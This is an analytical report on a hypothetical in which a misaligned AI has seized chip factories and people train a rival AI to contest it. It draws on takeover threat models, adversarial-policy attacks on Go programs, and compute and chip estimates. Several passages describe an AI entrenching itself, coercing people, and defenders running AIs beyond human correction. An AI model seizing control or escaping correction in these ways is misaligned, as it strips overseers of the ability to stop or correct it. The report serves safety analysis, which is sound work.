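# How much compute a rival AI would need to contest a more capable incumbent

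## The scenario and the quantities it turns on

AI safety researchers call a system "misaligned" when it pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. Some think a misaligned system could become so capable that nobody could correct it or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, discusses this possibility under the heading "loss of control". The experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas, such as operating without supervision.

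Suppose that a misaligned AI has entrenched itself, so that people have no direct way left to remove it, and that it controls the factories that make AI chips. A group of people wants to train a second AI to oppose it. Could they do it, and how much computing power would it take? This report calls the entrenched system the incumbent, the second system the counter-AI, and the group's effort to build it the project. The counter-AI would have to be good enough to contest the incumbent, which in brief means limiting what the incumbent can do. It would not necessarily have to match the incumbent.

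This scenario is hypothetical. No AI system controls the world's chip factories, nobody has trained a counter-AI, and nobody has directly measured how large a training run it would take. Any estimate has to be based on measurements made for other reasons, such as how many chips the leading companies use for their own models. At best, it can be accurate to an order of magnitude, showing whether the project needs hundreds of chips, hundreds of thousands, or more than exist.

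### Why people might want a second AI

The case for a counter-AI rests on doubts about what people could do without one. In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis, which holds that only a superintelligent (SI) agent can keep another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a position from which it could take over. The main reason to believe this is that a superintelligence might find strategies that people could not think of, or could not detect until too late. Carlsmith is therefore pessimistic about the chances of people who have only fairly weak AI systems to help them.

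Carlsmith finds the hypothesis "worryingly plausible" but not obviously true. He also warns that two superintelligent agents could cooperate to take over, so a counter-AI that people cannot trust might leave them worse off. He is writing about how to prevent a takeover before any system has entrenched itself, but in this scenario one already has. This probably strengthens the case for capable help, but the help arrives late, against an opponent with more resources.

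The incumbent would have a motive to interfere with a rival project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions keeping people from making powerful competing AIs as one reason an AI might deliberately wipe out humanity. The incumbent would therefore probably interfere with a project it noticed, and large orders of chips or electricity are hard to hide.

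An incumbent that controlled the factories could interfere effectively by cutting everyone else off from new chips. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory those chips need and the lithography machines that print their circuits. Barnett welcomes this concentration because it lets governments keep track of new chips. The project could not easily build its own plant, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

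That leaves the project with the chips that already exist and whatever it could divert from new production. The existing stock would shrink as it aged. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, such hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is disputed. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The scenario gives the incumbent control of the factories but doesn't specify who controls these companies' data centres. If the incumbent controls them too, the project has far less computing power to draw on.

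### Why the number of chips comes first

Some ways of getting chips can supply far more than others, so a rough estimate of how many the project needs is enough to rule many of them in or out. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. If the project needed a few hundred H100s, a rich sympathiser could pay for them, and they would fit in a modest building.

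Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, is at the other end of the scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Even half that many chips would be next to impossible to assemble in secret, so a project that needed 100,000 would have to win over the owner of an existing data centre or seize one. If it needed tens of millions, it would have to recapture the factories before it could train anything, and by then it would already have achieved much of what it wanted the counter-AI for.

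Besides enough chips, the project would need skilled people, training data, electricity, time and some protection from the incumbent. This report focuses on chips because there are fairly good data on them, whereas secrecy and political support have no unit of measurement, and because a plan with only a hundredth of the chips it needs would fail however well it did on everything else.

### What the chips are for

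The AI models in question are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model behaves. Large models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, stored as numbers in a file. The file is expensive to produce but easy to store. Barnett gives the size of the leading freely downloadable models as around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

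Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network an immense collection of text and other material. A language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly whenever it gets one wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge that is still unrefined.

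Post-training then refines the base model. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A program can often check answers in mathematics or computer code, so the model can practise on a very large number of problems. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which has produced much of the recent progress and increased the compute that post-training needs.

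Running a finished model, called inference, needs much less hardware than training it, at least for a single copy. In Barnett's comparison, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The project could therefore run its counter-AI on a small machine once training was over. But a single copy might not achieve anything, because the incumbent could presumably run a great many copies of itself, and models that reason at length use more computing for each answer.

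Two units of measurement recur throughout this report. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a 4 followed by 24 zeros. This figure measures the amount of work, not its speed. The same total could come from many chips in a month or fewer chips in a year, so converting it to a number of chips requires assumptions about how long the run lasted and how fast the chips actually ran.

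The other unit measures hardware. Accelerators, the chips designed for AI calculation, vary widely in computing power. They include Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. To add them up, Epoch AI converts each into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024. It divides the chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic now common in AI, by the H100's rate. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate instead, as its *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains.

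The conversion matters to anyone who might have to take whatever chips are available. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100, the Nvidia generation before the H100, counts as a little under a third of an H100e, and an H20, a weaker variant of the H100, counts as only about 15% of one, so 10,000 H20s would count as roughly 1,500 H100e. The conversion relies on rated specifications and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Both affect how well thousands of chips can work on one training run, so a collection of mixed and second-hand hardware would probably do worse than its H100e total suggests.

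### How much computing power there is now

Leading AI companies already use far more compute than the project would. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. It puts OpenAI at an estimated 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from about 1.25 to 2.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that a company with one million H100e could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

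The world total is harder to estimate because chips take time to ship and install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

| What | When | H100e | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
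| Colossus, then the leading AI supercomputer | March 2025 | about 0.2 million | Pilz and colleagues |
| Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre | November 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total use | End of 2025 | 1.7 million | Epoch AI |
| The five US developers together (sum of median estimates) | End of 2025 | about 6 million | Epoch AI |
| All AI chips in operation | End of 2025 | 12 to 16 million | Epoch AI |

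The largest single site has grown more than sevenfold in about twenty months, and the other figures are changing quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers have achieved this by using more chips at once, using better chips and training for longer. The total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold, so an estimate of the compute needed to train a leading model goes out of date within months.

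Chip supply grows more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The total stock has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, but that average includes the rush to buy chips in 2023.

A project with a fixed set of chips would fall further behind each year unless chip production collapsed altogether. Suppose the incumbent kept the world's stock of computing power growing at 3.3 times a year and let nobody else have a new chip. Even if no chips broke, those that existed when it took over would make up about 30% of the stock after one year and about 9% after two, and the project would have only a fraction of those chips. The incumbent might expand production faster than today's industry does, or more slowly if the takeover had damaged the economy that supplies the factories.

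### What goes into the estimate

The calculation starts from a baseline, the training compute of a known model, which outsiders can estimate reasonably well. This baseline reflects only the compute used to build that model with the methods of its day, whereas the project would be working later, with different help and against a stronger opponent.

Better algorithms and data lower the figure by letting developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. The estimates Barnett collects for this effect range from 3 to 60 times a year. The width of that range is a serious problem, because two people who agreed on everything else could have estimates that differ by a factor of twenty after one year of progress.

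Existing models may lower it further. Instead of training from scratch, the project could download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and continue training it. It could also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The capability gap has the opposite effect, because the counter-AI needs more training the further the incumbent is ahead of anything the project can start from. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, gives a rough measure of this gap. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into months of progress.

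The project would also need compute for work beyond the final training run. Developers test many ideas on a smaller scale before they commit to a large run, so a project with only enough chips for that one run would probably not know how to carry it out well. It would also have to check that its own AI was not misaligned, or it could create a second misaligned AI. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and the rest to inference, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final runs.

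These factors mostly multiply, so their errors do too. If all five were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of more than two hundred. Errors usually cancel to some extent, but the potential for compounding is a good reason to distrust any answer with more than one significant figure.

People who want to stop anyone from training a dangerously capable AI also need to know how little compute would be enough, and their work is some of the most relevant here. Scher and colleagues suggest prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allowing no more than 16 H100e in one place outside monitored facilities. These limits are far below the numbers in the table, but they are deliberately cautious, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Barnett adds that nobody can currently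 tell what a system will be able to do before training it. A regulator can set the limit low to allow for this uncertainty, but the project would have to commit its chips to a run and find out afterwards whether the run had been large enough.

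## What a weaker AI must be able to do to contest a stronger one

How capable the counter-AI has to be depends on what the project needs it to do. It might have to match the incumbent in general ability. It might only have to beat the incumbent in one domain, such as breaking into computer networks, and could be worse at everything else. Or the project might settle for denial, which means preventing the incumbent from achieving some of its goals. A counter-AI that kept the incumbent from controlling one country's power grid would have achieved denial even if it lost every other contest.

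Matching the incumbent presumably takes the most compute, but it is harder to say how much less the other two targets require. The closest measurements come from board games, where researchers know how much compute went into each player and can have the players compete thousands of times. Board games leave out nearly everything that makes a struggle over factories and power grids difficult, but they show how compute affects how often a player wins.

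### How often the weaker side wins

A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the weaker one's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a deficit of 400 points the exponent is 1, so P = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. The weaker player has a 36% chance at a deficit of 100 points and a 1% chance at 800.

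Whether 9% is hopeless depends on how many attempts the weaker side gets and how many it has to win. In ten contests with a 9% chance of winning each, the weaker side will win at least one about 61% of the time but will almost never win a majority. A counter-AI that needs only one win therefore has a much better chance than one that needs a majority. These figures assume that the contests are independent and that the weaker side survives its losses, but an incumbent that noticed the first attempt would probably prevent the other nine.

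### What compute buys in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how many Elo points an AI gains from a given amount of training compute in the game of Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. He saved about 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and had them play about 700 million games against one another.

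Between random play at the bottom and perfect play at the top, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, whatever the size of the board. Putting that figure into the Elo formula gives the weaker side's prospects:

| Stronger side's advantage in training compute | Elo gap | Weaker side's chance of winning a game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 150 | 30% |
| 6.3 times | 400 | 9% |
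| 10 times | 500 | 5% |
| 100 times | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Jones rounds the first row to one win in three and compares it to a lottery in which each side draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. He treats the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, so the general pattern seems to extend beyond Hex.

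These results are discouraging for a project with much less compute than its opponent. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, as if from a key insight, but it rose smoothly. If the same is true of more important contests, the project can't count on a breakthrough that lets it catch up without much more compute.

Performance in Hex does have a ceiling, though. On the 9×9 board, a model reached perfect play in under three hours on a single consumer graphics card, and more compute could not improve it further. An incumbent's lead would stop mattering in any domain where the counter-AI could also reach the ceiling. Some real tasks have one. For example, if two people encrypt a message with a random key as long as the message, keep the key secret and use it only once, no opponent can read the message, however capable. But the compute needed for perfect play in Hex rose sevenfold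 each time the board got one cell wider, so presumably neither side could get near the ceiling in a domain as open-ended as military strategy or scientific research.

Compute also helps during play, because an AlphaZero model searches through possible continuations before each move, and a bigger search usually finds a better move. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play, so a model with a tenth of its opponent's training could make up the difference by using about fifteen times as much compute during play. This works only up to a point, because each model's strength levelled off as its searches grew.

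The project could use this trade-off, because its chips become available once training ends. But the incumbent could do the same with many more chips. The trade-off would favour the project only if the incumbent had to spread its compute over many tasks while the counter-AI concentrated on one.

### Beating a stronger player without playing well

All of this relies on the assumption in Elo ratings that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it can fail in any game where one player has a weakness that a particular opponent knows how to exploit.

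In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Go programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

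During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage was that during training it could query KataGo's network on any position as often as it liked, although it could not see or copy the weights. The team started with an untrained network and had it play repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game against the full program, so the team started it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

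The first successful attack took about 20 days of computing on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, which is only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then changed KataGo's rules for passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

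So they trained another attacker against the patched program, using 2,223 V100-days of compute. That is about six of the chips running for a year, and the team estimated it at 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

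The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. The attacker otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

If strength in Go rose with compute as it does in Hex, an ordinary player with 14% of KataGo's compute would win about 8% of games against KataGo. The comparison between the two games is loose, but a specialised attacker with the same amount of compute won nearly all of its games. This is probably the best evidence that beating the incumbent in one domain could take much less compute than matching it, though it is no evidence that such an attacker could do anything else.

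### Whether defences hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that arise in the ring attack. KataGo could soon defeat the original attacker. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 V100-days, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developer's, which by then had been running for much longer. For another, they took KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to close it. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. After each defence they trained new attackers, with these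 results:

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 5% | 81% |
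| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The first row is the original attack, whose share falls from 14% to 10% because the newer estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher. In the last row, the attacker used more compute than the defender, a new program that the team had trained only briefly. That result suggests the weakness isn't limited to one kind of network, but it doesn't show that the attack takes little compute.

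The defences made attacks harder, but none held completely. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. With equal search, the nine-round version also lost about two-thirds of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022, even though it had started as a copy of that system and received further training. An incumbent that hardened itself in this way might become somewhat weaker in general.

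*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test, in a two-player game, of methods that train a player against a varied population of opponents. Wang and colleagues had hoped such training would make players harder to exploit, and almost all the resulting players were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But a new attacker that practised against each of them eventually won more than half its games against every one.

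### What carries over to an entrenched incumbent

In most of these experiments the attacker used between 5% and 26% of the defender's training compute. If that held for the incumbent, aiming for one domain would cut the project's training compute by a factor of about four to twenty. The reduction could be larger, since KataGo trained only on Go and a general system's training is spread over many domains. Tseng and colleagues also point out that Go should be unusually easy to defend, because a player has few legal moves and KataGo is so far above human level. If an AI can't be made safe from attack in Go, one that acts in the open world will probably be even harder to protect.

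The attackers could practise against KataGo because its network never changed during a match, it answered every query, and losing a game did them no harm. An entrenched incumbent could deny a rival this practice by refusing to interact with strangers, changing its weights often, or responding to a clumsy first attempt by finding and destroying the project. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go programs, in which the defender keeps updating while the attacker is learning.

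Defending against an attack that stays the same also took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took eighteen times as much compute as learning to resist them. A counter-AI might therefore be able to use each weakness only once, so it would need to save them for occasions that mattered.

A weaker AI might be able to practise on a substitute for the incumbent. Wang and colleagues tested their attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. People used the attacker's strategy more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others have since beaten several programs with the same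 strategy.

The project could look for weaknesses in models it can download and hope that the incumbent shares them, especially if the incumbent descends from one of those models or its developers used similar methods. Understanding why an attack works seems to matter more here than practicing it. But the project could not safely check whether the incumbent still had the weakness.

Having the incumbent's weights would solve the practice problem. Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker with full access to a Go program needs no training to win half its games, because it can play as a copy of the program. Copying the incumbent would not produce a trustworthy counter-AI, since a copy of a misaligned system would presumably be misaligned too. A stolen copy would still be very useful as a practice opponent, if the project could contain it.

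### Equal ability with a small share of resources

If the project did match the incumbent, its AI would be just as capable but would have far fewer chips, factories and machines to work with. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) discusses the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. Influence is flexible if it is useful for many different goals.

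The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too, so both would win, which is impossible. Christiano applies the idea more loosely. If people and their aligned AIs held 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI held 1%, the aligned side could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, have each group copy the unaligned AI's approach, and expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

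In the scenario, the proportions are reversed. A project with 100,000 H100e would have had less than 1% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and could have run correspondingly few copies of its AI. If it matched the incumbent perfectly, the assumption held, and computing power was the resource that counted, it could expect less than 1% of the influence.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* proves two results about games in which players compete for shares of a fixed total and the rules treat everyone alike. The first is that a group making up at least half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the players (and so on) can secure at least that fraction of the total on average, provided it knows the others' strategies. The second is that in some games a majority can leave everyone else with almost nothing. In Taylor's example, each player picks a number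 and the total goes to those who picked the most popular one. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, which outsiders can only guess. A minority therefore has no guarantee of a meaningful share in general, though it would get one in many games.

Most objections to the assumption make the project's position look worse. In the discussion below Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. An AI that defers to human wishes would also respect human mistakes, which a rival could exploit. Christiano replies that the owner's wish can be as broad as acquiring influence and keeping them in control of it, and that the AI would know as much as its unaligned rivals about which resources are useful. This answers part of the objection, but it assumes an aligned AI as capable as its rivals, which the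 project is struggling to build. Christiano also worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Speed also matters because, as Wei Dai mentions, gaining a similar amount of influence may not be enough if time is short. An incumbent that already controls the factories has a head start that no strategy can reproduce. It could also threaten people in ways that they could not threaten it, because people need food, clean air and medicine.

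### Denial

A small share of resources is less of a handicap if the project only wants to stop the incumbent from doing something. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. An incumbent that depends on a few chip plants and their suppliers has some very valuable points to protect, and sabotaging a plant is easier than running one. The project may therefore be able to stop the incumbent even if the Elo gap between them implies that it would fail in nine out of ten attempts.

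The counter-AI loses that advantage when it has to defend. The incumbent can target its data centre, its power supply and the people who work on it, and the incumbent also needs only one success. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would often fail to protect the world from bad ones, partly because attack is often easier than defence, but also because good AGIs would probably be short of resources and lack people's trust. Denial by sabotage therefore looks much more achievable than keeping a country's power grid running while the incumbent tries to shut it down.

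The lack of trust could hold back even a very capable counter-AI. One of the few solutions Byrnes considers feasible is to let friendly AGIs act as defenders without being open to human correction. The project would have good reason to refuse, having just seen what happens when people can't correct an AI. But a counter-AI that had to wait for human approval at every step would give the incumbent time to respond, and extra training compute would do little to make up for that delay.

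## From training operations to a number of chips

Whichever aim the project chose, it would need to work out how many chips its training required. It could do this with two formulas. The first estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. The second gives the number of chips needed to do that much computation in the time available.

### Counting the operations

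A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so reading a token costs about two operations per weight. In training, the computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. That costs about four more operations per weight: two to calculate the change and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. This gives the usual rule:

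training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the same thing as weights. Only the active ones count, because many of the largest models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides many of the weights into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, sends each token to six of the 384 experts in each layer, plus one more that every token passes through. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

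The rule leaves out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism that compares each token with earlier ones. The number of these operations grows with the length of the text, so the rule slightly underestimates the total, especially for models that train on long documents.

The second formula converts operations into chips:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

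Nvidia rates the H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs fall well short of this speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. A well-run cluster might achieve 40% of the rated speed, a share known as its utilisation.

### The DeepSeek-V4-Pro baseline

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good baseline because it was among the strongest downloadable models at release and DeepSeek published the two numbers used in the first formula. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the size of the training data as more than 32 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 49 billion by 32 trillion gives about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the Pro model's exact total of 33 trillion tokens would raise the result by 3%, far less than the other uncertainties.

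At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The baseline therefore takes about 6.6 million H100-hours, which the project could divide up in several ways:

| Length of run | H100s needed | Power | Households using as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | about 3,100 | 4.6 MW | 3,800 |
| 180 days | about 1,500 | 2.3 MW | 1,900 |
| One year | about 750 | 1.1 MW | 940 |

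The power figures assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at xAI's Colossus. This covers the chips, the rest of the servers, and cooling. A slower run draws less power but doesn't save energy. The run in each row of the table uses about 10 gigawatt-hours.

Even the largest of these clusters has less than 2% of the chips in Colossus. However, the baseline includes only the compute for one successful pre-training run. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then combined them into one model by distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no compute figure for that stage, and the formula doesn't cover it.

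The baseline also includes little allowance for training problems. While training the V4 models, DeepSeek had loss spikes, in which a model's error suddenly jumps. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The company then found two techniques that worked, without fully understanding why. One slows training by about 20% while active, so DeepSeek used it only after a spike and lost little time overall. The project could copy both techniques, but a different design might bring different problems.

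### Checking the method against real runs

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, allows a direct check because DeepSeek reported how long its chips ran. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which should take 2.3 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

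The estimate is therefore about 17% too low, which is a good result for such a simple method. The true utilisation was nearer 33%. If the project achieved only the utilisation DeepSeek did with V3, the baseline would rise to 8 million H100-hours, or about 3,700 chips for 90 days.

A less experienced team might do considerably worse. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, publishes its training runs as they happen. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), it had ten full-time staff when it began its largest run in August 2026, for a model with 23 billion active parameters. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a plan to train the model on 18.75 trillion tokens, using 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months on 792 chips in eleven Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems.

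The first formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within about 4% of Marin's own figure. Nvidia rates each of these chips at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the second formula gives roughly 40 days for 792 of them, well short of the three months Marin planned. That plan implies that Marin expected a utilisation of only about 18%, unless it left a lot of slack in the schedule.

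Mixture-of-experts models are probably part of the reason. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer, and Huxiu reports that the team had to write its own software for this. Marin had seen a similar loss with an earlier mixture-of-experts model, which Hall says should in theory have trained 6.7 times as fast as the team's older design but trained only 3.6 times as fast on Google chips. At 18% utilisation, the baseline would need about 7,000 H100s for 90 days.

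The second formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how many operations a given number of chips can perform in a given time. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train A.X K2, a model supported by the South Korean government, for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, which is 30% of the baseline, so the project could not have trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on that schedule.

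These checks suggest that the operation count for pre-training is accurate to within several per cent, but the utilisation figure could be wrong by a factor of about two. A range of 3,000 to 7,000 chips for a 90-day run seems fair. That uncertainty is much smaller than the disagreement over algorithmic progress.

### How far the project can trade chips for time

On paper, the project could keep halving the number of chips by doubling the length of the run, but the chips must have enough memory between them for training. They have to store every parameter, including those of idle experts, along with the latest correction to each parameter and several running averages that the training algorithm uses. With common settings this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 26 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing all this would take about 320 of them, with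 no room left for intermediate results.

The project could move some of this into the servers' ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower. It probably wouldn't need to, because a run on only 320 chips would take nearly two and a half years, and other problems would arise first.

One of them is that better methods could overtake a long run. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year and the project can't change its methods halfway through. A run that would take longer than 1/ln(g) years would then finish sooner if the project waited for better methods before starting. Barnett's lowest figure for algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, gives a limit of about eleven months, and the highest, a factor of 60, gives about three months. This assumes that somebody outside the incumbent's control is still improving the methods and sharing them. If research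 stopped after the takeover, waiting would gain the project nothing, and a longer run would make more sense.

A long run also gives the incumbent more time to find the data centre and to increase its lead. A small cluster is easier to hide, but it has to stay hidden for longer. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

Hardware failure matters less at this scale than one might expect. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Most came from faulty chips or memory. The interruptions came roughly every three hours, or once per 2,100 chip-days. At that rate, the baseline would have about 130 interruptions, however the project divided the work between chips and days. They would come about every 17 hours in a 90-day run and about every three days in a year-long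 run.

Developers deal with such interruptions by saving the state of the model often and keeping spare machines ready. A normal company can also buy replacements, but the project may not be able to, so starting with more chips than the formula requires would be sensible.

### Splitting the run between several data centres

This section has so far assumed that all the chips are in one place, with fast links between them. The project may have to use several smaller sites instead, because no single site has enough chips or because a large one would attract attention.

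The difficulty is communication between sites. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site trains a complete copy of the model on a different share of the text. After every step, the sites exchange their corrections and average them so that all copies stay identical. This is manageable within a data centre, where Avraham and colleagues put links inside a server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and links between servers at tens of gigabytes per second. A good home internet connection carries a few hundred megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

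Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy for many steps without talking to the others. The sites then compare notes. If all of them started with weights θ₀ and the M sites ended with θ₁ to θ_M, the average change is

Δ = [(θ₀ − θ₁) + (θ₀ − θ₂) + … + (θ₀ − θ_M)] ÷ M

A second training algorithm treats Δ as a single large correction and applies it to the shared weights. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than averaging the copies. If the sites communicate every 30 steps, they send a thirtieth as much data as they would by communicating every step.

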